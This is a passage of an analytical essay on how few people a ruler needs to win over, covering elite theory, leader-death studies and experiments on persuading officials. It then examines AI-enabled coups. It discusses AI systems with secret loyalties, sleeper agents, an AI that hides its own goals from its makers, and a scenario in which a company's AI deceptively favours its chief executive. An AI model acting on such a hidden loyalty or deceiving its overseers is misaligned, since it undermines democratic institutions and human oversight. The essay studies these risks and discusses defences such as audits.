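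The public's reaction is a check that no list of officials includes. Someone who won over all 275 Americans could still provoke millions of people by having those officials cancel an election. Officials know this in advance. *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* (Walker, 1966) summarises, and then criticises, the view that leaders shape policy to fit voters' likely reactions even when voters never contact them. On that view, a legislator who has taken a donor's money still has a reason to refuse to cast a vote that would lose him his seat.

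But citizens need to see the line being crossed. When an elected parliament passes a law in the usual way, people can't easily tell that one person arranged the votes, and they have no obvious moment to act. Hidden control may therefore provoke less resistance than an open seizure of power. Members of a ruling coalition can also have trouble knowing when to act. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) starts from the observation that dictators often take power from their own supporters, including some strong enough to resist. Each supporter may be waiting to see what the others do.

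### What happens when a leader dies

If officials, courts and citizens limit what a leader can do, replacing the leader should change less where those limits are stronger. The effect of replacing a leader is hard to measure because leaders usually leave office for reasons connected to how the country is doing. Studying leaders who died of a heart attack or in a plane crash avoids this problem, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

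Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used such deaths to study the effect of leaders on economic growth. Their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Seventy-seven of them died in office of natural causes or in accidents, and 57 of those deaths had usable growth figures for the years before and after. Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, excluding the year of the death. They tested whether growth had changed more than it normally did in those countries.

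The variance of the shifts in growth after a leader's death was 31 percent higher than normal. Some countries did better after the death and some did worse, so the average change was close to zero. China grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and by 5.9 percent afterwards. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

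The effect came from autocracies. The variance was 62 percent higher than normal around the deaths of 29 autocrats, but no higher than normal around the deaths of 22 democratic leaders. The effect was especially strong for nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, while Jones and Olken could not detect one for the 15 whose countries had parties. They also found a shift in inflation after autocrats died, but no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade or armed conflict.

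These results support the critics' argument in democracies, but they suggest that one leader can matter a great deal in an autocracy without parties. Someone who influenced that leader might not need to influence a few thousand others. Leaders of the poorest countries had no detectable effect, even though most of those in the sample were autocrats. Jones and Olken speculate that these countries' states were too weak to carry out their leaders' wishes.

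The method measures differences between one leader and the next, so it would miss the influence of anyone who controlled both, such as a hidden patron who chose the dead president and his successor. It could also miss the power of a leader who dominated the courts and the budget without changing growth much. Twenty-two deaths is a small sample, and later work has questioned the contrast between autocracies and democracies. *Shrinking dictators* estimates that leaders' effects are at least as large in democracies as in autocracies. Growth in autocracies varies more for other reasons, so a leader's record there is a poorer guide to what the leader contributed.

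### An efficient market for power

A broader objection is that rivals will adapt to anyone who gains too much power, whatever method that person uses. In an online exchange about whether a superhumanly persuasive AI could take over a country through human allies, one writer recounts a friend's view that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, bargains disappear because traders compete for them. Similarly, if a few thousand officials were enough to control governments and were easy to win over, other ambitious people would already be competing for them. The friend added that societies notice strange events and push back, whereas a computer stays open to an attack until somebody fixes it.

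This competition might work like three factions dividing 90 million dollars by majority vote. A and B agree to take 45 million each. C, who would get nothing, offers B 60 and keeps 30. A would now get nothing, so it offers C 45. The faction left out can always offer one of the other two more than it is getting, so no agreement is stable.

According to the summary of his work in *Dahl* (2014), Dahl thought late in his career that theorists of minority rule had forgotten a basic lesson of economics. Every political party may have a small group in charge, as every company does, but parties that compete for votes don't gain a monopoly over voters, just as competing companies don't gain one over customers.

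The writer replied that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon had taken over large countries, then considered two objections. The first is that even these men had to work within constraints set by other people. The writer agreed but thought this mattered little, because twentieth-century dictators could still order the weapons and factories they wanted, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. The second is that they were lucky to live in times of crisis. Lenin did fail for years before a war gave him his chance. But he and Hitler had set out their plans in print years earlier, which the writer thought would be a strange coincidence if intention had played no part. Someone patient could also back many candidates and give more support to those who made progress.

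These examples show that competition for power sometimes fails, but not how often, because they leave out the people who wanted the same power and didn't get it. The writer conceded that most people with such ambitions fail. A commenter suggested that better tools of persuasion might draw more people into the contest and spread power more evenly, though another reader thought the owners of the most expensive machinery might increase their lead.

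The history of these dictators favours the objection when it is applied to control of the whole world. Napoleon and Hitler each controlled one state and then much of Europe, but alliances of other governments defeated both.

Hitler's rise is also mixed evidence about how many people one person needs. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him chancellor in January 1933 after a few advisers persuaded him to. The advisers considered Hitler only because his party had won about a third of the vote two months earlier and had about 850,000 members.

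## The argument that advanced AI reduces the number of people needed

Hitler came to power with 850,000 party members behind him, and Plahotniuc ran Moldova through deputies, prosecutors and mayors. A future ruler who could hand that work to AI systems would have far fewer people to win over and keep. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They define an AI-enabled coup as an illegitimate seizure of state power by a person or small group relying on advanced AI.

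### What people do for a ruler

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because so many people objected to the way it governed. He thought that a regime with powerful enough AI might be able to replace people who refused to cooperate.

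Selectorate theory gives a rough idea of what a leader would save. In the one-period version, a leader with 100 units to spend, a winning coalition of 500 and a selectorate of 1,000 must pay her supporters at least 50 units in total. If AI systems take over the jobs of 490 of those supporters, she needs only ten people and the minimum falls to 1 unit.

But that assumes she can still choose those ten from a thousand candidates. Suppose only 20 engineers know how to run the systems, and the ten have to come from that group. Each engineer then has an even chance of a place under the next leader, and the minimum rises to 50 again. Automation makes support cheap only if the people who remain are also easy to replace. Forethought expects that AI could eventually replace even the allies who helped the leader take power.

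A smaller group is also less likely to be betrayed by a member. If each participant in an illegal plan has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others, a plan with 500 participants has less than a 1 percent chance of staying secret. The chance is 37 percent with 100 participants and 90 percent with ten.

Some coups have needed very few people even without AI. Forethought cites 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Davidson, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, explains that soldiers don't want to fight one another or end up on the losing side. Each therefore tries to guess whom the others will back, so a minority can win by convincing the rest that it has already won.

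These numbers don't count the people who had to stand aside. Ten soldiers could take over Ghana only because thousands of others did not stop them, and in Gabon, French troops put M'Ba back in office within days. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Forethought worries that AI systems might lack this loyalty.

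### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three risk factors, each of which removes the need for a different group of people.

Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce openly obeys one leader rather than the law or an institution. In one of Forethought's examples, a country buys robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but don't make clear which comes first. A human officer might refuse an illegal order to close the legislature, but these robots might carry it out. Davidson thinks the American Constitution was clearly meant to limit the president's control over the armed forces, but he is not confident that its text would make such a robot army illegal.

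A leader who wants such systems has to get them approved in public, so legislators, judges and officials can still stop him then. In another of Forethought's examples, the courts allow a president to replace government staff with loyal AI, and he does so despite resignations and an outcry in the press. He needs the courts' cooperation once, whereas a leader with a human workforce needs his staff's cooperation every time he gives an order. Influencing the single decision about whom the machines obey could therefore give him lasting control.

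A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to advance the interests of one person or group. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI developers are the most likely to create one. One compromised model could affect a whole workforce, because developers make many copies of each model and use existing models to help build new ones. Officials would buy the systems believing that the systems obeyed the law, so nobody would have to persuade those officials to support a coup. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

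Such a loyalty can be narrow or broad. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a paper by Kwon and colleagues that classifies these loyalties by how many conditions can activate them and how many actions they can produce. A system with a very narrow loyalty takes one fixed action when it receives one signal. This might disrupt a government, but controlling one would require systems that could judge for themselves when and how to help the person they are loyal to.

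Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI. A leader with it would need fewer weapons engineers, lawyers, strategists and propagandists, and his opponents would have no AI as capable. Exclusive access also makes the other two easier to obtain, because the AI could give technical help and political advice.

| Risk factor | Most likely user | People the leader no longer needs to win over | People who could still stop the leader |
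|---|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Head of state | Soldiers and civil servants whom AI has replaced | Legislators, judges and officials who decide whether to allow the systems |
| Secret loyalty | Head of an AI developer | Officials who would refuse if they knew | Colleagues and auditors who might notice, and buyers who might go elsewhere |
| Exclusive access | Either | Experts whose work AI can do | Anyone who could give others access to equally good AI |

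### What the AI would have to be able to do

Forethought's argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, controlling military systems, planning strategy, running public administration, persuading people and attacking computer networks. Forethought also assumes there are robots that could replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025, it said these abilities were far beyond those of existing systems, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years.

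The number of copies matters as much as their skill. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a developer could afford to run millions or billions of copies, if each needed no more computation than a human brain. A year has 8,760 hours and the average American works about 1,800 of them, so a million copies running nonstop would work as many hours as 4.9 million people. That is more than the civilian workforce of the US federal government. Replacing people in physical work depends on progress in robotics. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run in early 2025 and could cost less than $1 after production expanded.

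These abilities might not all arrive together. In August 2025 Davidson told Filan that early studies of AI persuasion had surprised him, and that he expected strategic planning to take longer. Models train on many conversations, which show what persuades people, but on far less evidence of whether a political plan worked. A leader might therefore have AI that writes excellent propaganda years before AI that can guide him through a constitutional crisis, and would need human advisers in the meantime. Forethought responds that once AI can do AI research, progress may become so fast that the missing abilities appear at around the same time.

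### A company head behind the president

A fictional scenario by a forecasting group, AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, shows what one person's control might look like afterwards. It depends on four assumptions:

- Developers can give AI the goals they intend.
- Other people cannot reliably check what those goals are.
- One company and one country are well ahead of the rest.
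- The head of that company wants power and takes it when he gets the chance.

The group admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, because developers who can't tell what goals an AI has will struggle to know whether they gave it the right ones. It leaves readers to judge how dubious the fourth assumption is.

In the scenario, the company's AI is secretly loyal to its chief executive. The government merges rival American projects into his, and the AI soon advises almost everyone with ambition but gives him and his allies the best help. A politician close to him wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive then gradually replaces the president's other advisers with his own loyalists.

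He could use the AI to stage an open coup but sees no need to. The AI Futures Project compares him to a shogun, a military ruler who governed Japan in the name of an emperor without real power. Chinese diplomats negotiate with him before the two presidents hold a ceremonial meeting. Congress and the president keep their titles, perhaps permanently, while he controls the American share of the future and has influence well beyond it.

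This resembles Plahotniuc's position in Moldova, since neither man holds the office needed to sign the orders. But Plahotniuc needed many people who knew whom they were working for. In the scenario, voters still vote and officials still sign orders, and most of them don't realise that one man is directing the result. The AI reduces the number of people who have to cooperate knowingly, though almost as many people still have to act.

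The team's guesses of the probability that a company head uses AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 percent, assuming AI itself does not take over. The probability would be higher if it included small groups. Multiplying by the chance that AI does not take over removes this assumption. The range becomes 1.8 to 18 percent if that chance is 90 percent, and 1 to 10 percent if it is 50 percent.

Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, which he called "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might require two steps, each about 40 percent likely, which gives 16 percent, and then wondered whether to go higher because a head of state or a company could attempt one. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson* also gives 10 percent, over the next 30 years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about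 0.35 percent a year.

These figures are weak evidence. They come from people who chose to study the risk and may take it more seriously than others do. Even within the AI Futures team, the highest guess is ten times the lowest.

### The smallest group that could cause disruption

In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. According to Anthropic, the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A forum post from May 2026, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, argues that such a model reduces the "minimum viable coalition" needed for targeted disruption. A few people could do what once took a larger, more expert team, and could do it during a disputed election or succession crisis.

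Being able to cause disruption is not the same as having a winning coalition, since disruption does not put anyone in office. Suppose a faction needs 50 technical specialists to cause a crisis and then 51 deputies to form a government. If AI lets five specialists do the work of 50, the total falls from 101 to 56. Better hacking alone can't bring it below 51. According to the post, the group would rely on existing political, bureaucratic or security relationships to claim authority, so it would still have to win over officials.

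One commenter doubted that much had changed, even for the technical part. The commenter wrote that motivated people in their twenties can already break into important systems with ordinary tools, and that a newly discovered flaw is rarely the decisive part of an attack. Another thought the first AI-enabled takeovers might happen in rogue countries. A reply suggested that the most vulnerable countries might be those with little state capacity, a few critical points in their digital infrastructure and weak civilian control of the army.

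The post also raises concerns about who decides which organisations can use such a model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access to Mythos so they could find and fix their own security weaknesses. The post welcomes this as a precedent but objects that one private company chose whom to protect, without any agreed public criteria. The security of governments could therefore depend on a few people at an AI developer whom those governments never appointed. The post expects plotters to put pressure on these people or try to infiltrate the company.

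### Rivals may catch up

A leader has exclusive access only while nobody else has comparable AI. According to the same post, there is no credible reason why other leading developers would stay far behind Mythos, and openly available models should eventually follow. If so, any one company's advantage would be brief. Forethought agrees that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, because people could keep one another in check.

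Cost trends suggest that many organisations could copy a two-year-old AI model, but very few could afford to develop the newest one. According to Forethought's 2025 figures, the cost of developing the most advanced models was growing 2.5 times a year, while the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by two-thirds a year. At those rates, if computing prices stayed the same, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $110 million to match two years later. By then the most advanced model would cost more than $6 billion.

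Catching up gives more groups the means to cause disruption, but it also gives more people the means to resist, which mostly reduces the risk of one person's lasting control.

The main reply is that a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does now. Davidson estimated a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A four-month lead would then be as large as a three-year lead had been before. Governments might also merge the leading projects for security reasons, which would remove the competition.

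The objection applies much less to heads of state. A government could buy AI from five equally capable developers and require every system to obey the president. Competition would not prevent this, because if some developers refused, the government could buy from the others.

Even one serious rival company would help a good deal in guarding against a company head. Davidson suggested that each company's AI could check the other's for secret loyalties, and that one company's system could operate a military robot while the other's could shut it down. If each system independently had a 5 percent chance of being compromised, there would be a 0.25 percent chance that both were, and even then they might be loyal to different people.

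### The ruler cannot be sure of the AI's loyalty

Filan raised a problem for any company head who wants a secretly loyal AI. If the AI can hide its loyalty to him from everyone else, it may also be able to hide other goals from him. He might think he was taking power for himself and find out later that he had taken it for the AI. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about its own scenario, in which an AI that serves the chief executive looks identical from the outside to one that is using him and will later turn on him.

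Davidson replied that the company could have good evidence of its AI's loyalty. If the company trained a system to deceive outside auditors by passing their tests, the system might still be unable to deceive the company, whose own tests would be more sophisticated. He also expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can deceive their makers unaided, because creating such loyalties could involve a large, organised research effort.

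Whether the danger would deter someone depends on what that person has to lose. Suppose an executive values his present life at U and a successful takeover at V, and gives disaster a value of zero. Let q be the chance that the AI has hidden goals of its own, and assume that the takeover otherwise succeeds. If the danger arises only when he attempts it, the attempt is worth

(1 − q)V,

and he should hold back if that is less than U. With V at 100 and q at 5 percent, the attempt is worth 95. It would deter an executive who values his present life at 98, but not one who values it at 80. The executive in the AI Futures scenario fears that the government will soon push him aside, which lowers what he stands to lose.

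Davidson then pointed out that a company might spread its AI widely anyway. If an AI with hidden goals would cause a disaster whether or not the executive attempted a takeover, his present life is worth only (1 − q)U. Both sides of the comparison are now multiplied by 1 − q, so q no longer affects the choice, and he should go ahead if V is greater than U.

Filan answered that an attempt would involve spreading the AI further and faster than the company otherwise would, and Davidson accepted this. Let U be the value a person places on his present life. If the chance of disaster is 5 percent without an attempt and 10 percent with one, making the attempt is worth 90 and not making it is worth 0.95U. The danger now deters anyone whose U is above about 95, which means cautious and contented people, who were probably the least likely to try.

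Human rulers have never been able to verify their generals' loyalty either. But generals have different ambitions, so a ruler can set them against one another, and they rarely all turn on him at once. The likeness that had made ten thousand copies of one AI model all obey him might also make them all turn on him together.

Other people might also discover the AI's secret loyalty, even if the ruler trusts it. Davidson noted that someone could apply a new test to a stored copy of the model years later. Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do. Kwon and colleagues call the threat "serious but addressable". An openly loyal AI has no hidden loyalty to discover, but the leader who relies on it still has to trust it.

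### Institutions may be slow to adopt AI

AI systems with singular or secret loyalties give a leader little control until governments and armies use them for important work. Forethought expects gradual adoption, but thinks military competition or a crisis could rush it.

Partial automation would still make a difference. When officials at five levels each carry out 90 percent of the instructions they receive, 59 percent of the original order is carried out. If AI systems that carried out everything they received replaced two of those levels, the figure would rise to 73 percent, and if they replaced four, it would rise to 90 percent. Loyal AI in the civil service could also help a leader monitor and censor opponents before the army had any autonomous weapons.

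Davidson thinks a coup could succeed even if most military AI systems were not loyal to the coup's leader. In his example, 10 percent of the systems are secretly loyal to one person and the other 90 percent take no action in a constitutional crisis. The 10 percent would be enough, because nothing would stop them. A rule that sounds neutral, such as staying out of politics, can therefore help whoever acts first.

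But the example also assumes that human soldiers stay out of the fight. The Soviet plotters of 1991 failed partly because some army units sided with Yeltsin. As long as people command much of an army, any of their units might do the same, so a leader with loyal machines still has to persuade or intimidate them. During a slow transition, the number of people who could stop a coup might fall much more slowly than the number of soldiers.

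Davidson also doubted that a company head could easily control an automated army. Hundreds of specialised systems, rather than one general-purpose model, would probably operate the hundreds of types of equipment. The military and its contractors would be checking for flaws, if only because they feared Chinese spies. He thought it might be impossible to make all these systems secretly obey one person. A head of state would have less difficulty, since he could demand obedience openly.

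Slow adoption is therefore a stronger objection to a company coup than to a gradual takeover by a president. It does give legislatures and courts more time to act against a president, but that helps only if they are still independent enough to do so.

### Challengers could use AI too

AI that can advise a president on how to outmanoeuvre the courts can also advise the opposition on how to defend them. Cheap persuasion might help an unknown candidate more than a ruler who already controls television. Filan raised this point more generally when asking Davidson why other people would not use powerful AI to stop anyone who misused it.

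Davidson answered that the two sides might have equally good AI but unequal power. Suppose a president issues an illegal order. The opposition's AI finds the legal flaw within minutes and drafts a challenge, and the court rules against him. If the police and military systems obey only the president, nobody can enforce the ruling, because the opposition cannot install its own software on the army's robots.

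Equal access to persuasion and legal advice could help opponents win the argument before a government decides whom its AI systems should obey, but it would help them much less afterwards. Forethought therefore recommends sharing AI that is good at strategy and persuasion as widely as possible, including with legislators from several parties.

Access to the same product does not guarantee equal help either. In the AI Futures scenario, almost everyone uses the same AI, but it secretly serves one man's interests when it advises his rivals. Challengers would need systems they had good reason to trust, which would probably have to come from a different developer.

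### If one developer pulls far ahead

The objection about rivals is weakest if one developer has a large and lasting lead, because no other developer would be close enough to check it. Challengers would have to rely on inferior AI or on the leader's own systems. Forethought warns that outsiders might no longer understand the technology well enough to detect a secret loyalty.

Slow adoption would also give less protection. Governments would find it harder to refuse a system far better than any alternative, especially if they feared that another country would use it first. Every defence contractor might also depend on the same supplier. A small group might even secretly build its own autonomous weapons rather than wait for the army to adopt them. Davidson considered this route less certain than his others because it relies heavily on what superhuman AI could achieve with a few factories.

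The ruler would still have a problem of trust, and it could get worse. If no other developer had a comparable AI, he might have to test his system's loyalty with copies of itself, which might share any hidden goals it had. An impatient ruler might go ahead despite this risk, though a careful one would hold back.

A large lead in AI would also reduce the number of people needed to control the whole world. Forethought argues that a coup in the leading country could eventually give the coup's leaders effective control over the rest of the world, without their having to win over the ministers of 97 governments. Alliances of other states defeated Napoleon and Hitler, but those states could match their enemies' weapons.

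Davidson does not expect the United States to dominate other countries to this extent while power within it remains divided. Many American groups value trade and good relations with allies, and competing companies would sell AI abroad at lower prices than a single seller would. Someone who had taken control of the country could override those groups and force the companies to charge foreign buyers whatever he chose.

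## How far officials can be persuaded

Legislators, judges and officials would have to allow a leader to hand an army or a civil service over to machines under the leader's control. Researchers have measured how readily mayors, judges, state legislators and members of Congress change what they do. Some found substantial effects and others found none. The results seem to depend largely on who made the request and how much the official stood to lose by agreeing.

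### Mayors who heard about research

Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have wide powers over local policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 of them at a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters, which tell taxpayers when a tax is due and that they could face a fine. The instructor described trials in which such letters had increased tax payments. The other 937 mayors were not invited.

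About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended. When surveyors phoned the towns 15 to 24 months later, 32 percent of those in the uninvited group were using reminders. Attending the session raised the figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points, and it applies only to mayors who chose to come. Averaged over all invited mayors, the effect was about 4 points.

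The request was easy to accept because the mayors already wanted more tax revenue, and the letters were cheap, simple to send and not obviously political. Hjort and colleagues warn that changing a leader's beliefs may have less effect when a policy is expensive or politically sensitive. The result fits Mills's view that leaders readily agree to what they already want.

In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, the same researchers measured how far a single study changes an official's beliefs. Each official guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their town. Those who then saw the result of a real study moved their guesses, on average, about a third of the way towards it. At that rate, an official who expected a gain of 10 and read about a gain of 4 would revise the guess to about 8. About a quarter did not change their guess.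 Officials gave more weight to larger studies, and they were no more receptive to results that confirmed their existing beliefs.

### Judges who took an economics course

American federal judges changed their decisions on much more contentious questions. From 1976, the legal scholar Henry Manne ran a two-week economics course for them, funded by businesses and conservative foundations. The course paid for the judges to stay at a beachside hotel, and they could bring their families. By 1990, forty percent of federal judges had attended, including appointees of both parties.

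*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compared how judges' decisions changed after they took Manne's course with changes among judges who attended in other years. Manne admitted judges in the order they applied, and for about a decade more applied than he could take, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck.

After the course, appeal judges used about 0.3 standard deviations more economic language in their opinions. They also became about 15 percent more likely to vote against the federal agencies that regulate labour and the environment. Trial judges became more likely to send offenders to prison.

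Suppose a judge who used to vote against an agency in 40 percent of cases now does so 15 percent more often, or in 46 percent of cases. If three such judges hear an appeal together and vote independently, the agency's chance of losing rises from 35 to 44 percent, so it loses about nine more cases in every hundred. The course's donors could welcome that influence, but it would not give them control of a branch of government, because they could not have known which nine cases would change and would still have lost most of the hundred.

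The evidence is weaker than a true experiment would provide. In some versions of the analysis, judges' votes on the agencies were already moving in the same direction in the three years before they attended. The effects on language and on agency votes also do not hold up when courts and years with more cases are given more weight. Ash and colleagues could estimate only the course's short-run effects, because nearly all the comparison judges eventually took it.

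### Lobbyists who changed nothing

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer worked with three lobbyists in two American states for *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023). In four experiments, the lobbyists gave information about pending bills or budget items to randomly chosen legislators. The researchers then counted how many legislators publicly supported the proposals, by cosponsoring a bill in the first experiment and by posting on Twitter in the others.

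| Date | Lobbyist and method | Legislators | Support without the information | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| May 2016 | College lobbyist, by email | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| January 2017 | The same lobbyist, by email and post | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| March 2018 | Head of a trade association, by email | 196 | 0% | 0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The first experiment is the most informative, because the advocate met nearly all his legislators face to face and cosponsoring is an ordinary way to support a bill. After adjusting for differences between the bills, Camp and colleagues estimated an effect of −1.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −5 to 3. This interval rules out an effect as large as the one estimated for the Brazilian mayors who attended their session. The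 Twitter experiments are less informative, because hardly anyone posted, whether or not a lobbyist had briefed them.

In the first experiment, an employee of the legislature gave the same information to other members, and 26.7 percent of the briefed members' decisions were in favour. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust their own staff more than they trust lobbyists. That is plausible, and in an earlier experiment the same employee raised cosponsorship by about 5 points. But in the later experiment, he happened to brief members on two especially popular bills more often than on the rest. When the researchers adjusted for this, his effect fell from about 10 points to 4, with an interval that includes zero.

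The experiments also left out some of the most influential legislators. The college lobbyist could not randomly choose whether to contact party leaders, so the researchers excluded them, and the last experiment omitted important committee leaders too. The lobbyists also made their case after the content of the proposals was largely settled. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more effect earlier, when they can help draft a bill or win over the few people who decide whether it advances.

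A more general explanation is the piranha problem from statistics. Party leaders, journalists, voters, donors and colleagues all try to influence the same legislator, and they can't all have large, consistent and independent effects on one vote. If they did, legislators' positions would change far more than they do, so most appeals must fail most of the time.

### What a donation gets

Donors do seem to get access to officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that the visitors were constituents.

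Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often to people they knew were donors. For members of Congress and their chiefs of staff, Mic's *A New Experiment Reveals Who Your Congressman Is Really Working For* puts the rates at 12.5 percent for donors and 2.4 percent for constituents. The offices didn't know who the donors were or how much they had given. According to a summary from the Scholars Strategy Network, these were ordinary donors, and big ones could presumably get a hearing much more easily.

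Random assignment matters here because donation records can make money look more or less influential than it is. If donors give mostly to politicians who already agree with them, money will appear to have bought support that those politicians would have given anyway. If donors give to doubters and some change their minds, the recipients may still look less supportive than politicians who already agreed and received nothing.

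However, Kalla and Broockman measured only access, not votes or whether a meeting changed anyone's position. Even when the visitors were donors, seven in eight offices did not offer a meeting with the member or chief of staff.

### AI against expert human persuaders

Two studies published in 2025 had already shown that conversations with AI can change political opinions. Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that AI could shift voters' preferences. A team led by Kobi Hackenburg reported in *Science* that AI persuaded people best by giving them information, and that conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. Neither study showed whether AI could be more persuasive than people who were good at persuasion.

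In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

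The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. Many later returned for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
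|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims, which were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

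In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control conversation, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated their opinions again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

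Hackenburg and colleagues expect that persuasive AI could strengthen people who are already powerful, because governments, large companies and well-funded campaigns can most easily get the best systems. If everyone has access, power could instead go to the developers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. But the researchers also describe how cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents, and how voters might be better informed if the AI's claims were accurate.

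Someone with persuasive AI might also try to persuade the voters whom officials fear, rather than the officials themselves. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support and can pay to change public opinion. The cost rises faster than the size of the change. If it rose with the square, for example, moving 10 percent of the public would cost a hundred times as much as moving 1 percent. An elite with no rival would therefore prefer an almost evenly divided public, since it could reverse a policy later by moving very few people. If a rival will also hold power, the elite may prefer to push opinion further to one side, so that moving it back would be expensive for the rival.

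This is theory, with no data on whether the persuasion would work. It also assumes small groups are easier to persuade than large ones, which may not be true of a cabinet. Ten ministers could be harder to persuade than ten thousand voters if each minister has advisers, a party and a public record to defend.

### How officials differ from survey participants

The people in Hackenburg's experiments agreed to take part, talked to strangers and lost nothing by changing their minds. An official's situation differs in several ways, not all of which make persuasion harder.

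An official's staff usually read her messages, decide who gets a meeting and check the claims people make to her. An AI that persuades by producing 37 factual claims in a conversation might do worse if an adviser has a week to look them up. But people can also influence an official through her staff. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by talking to their aides, though only when they took the aides to dinner instead of making the same case in the capitol. In Brazil, when mayors attended the session, their tax officials also came to hold more accurate beliefs about reminder letters, so an argument that reaches one person in an office can spread to others.

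A legislator who is convinced by an argument may still vote with her party against it, because the party's leaders decide whether she gets a committee seat or a place on the ballot. In a tightly disciplined party, it may be worth persuading only the leader.

Officials have also often taken public positions. A senator who has campaigned against a bill has to explain herself if she decides to support it, whereas a survey participant can move from 30 to 50 on a private scale without explaining it to anyone. Opposition alone did not prevent persuasion in Hackenburg's studies, where 48 percent of those who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various human persuaders. Knowing more about the issue reduced the AI's lead over humans only slightly. Professional training also did not keep new ideas from influencing the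 federal judges.

After a conversation changes an official's mind, opponents, journalists and colleagues will give the official reasons to change it back. Even among people who faced no such pressure, the effect of a single conversation had mostly worn off within months. Someone who wanted lasting influence would have to keep talking to the official, or be the source the official consults every day, as an AI adviser could be.

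Having fewer targets does allow much more effort on each one. The judges spent two weeks on economics, rather than 14 minutes. A human tutor would need about 93 years to spend two weeks with each of the 2,425 ministers in 97 governments. An AI could tutor them all at once if they agreed to attend.

### Ten switches out of 69

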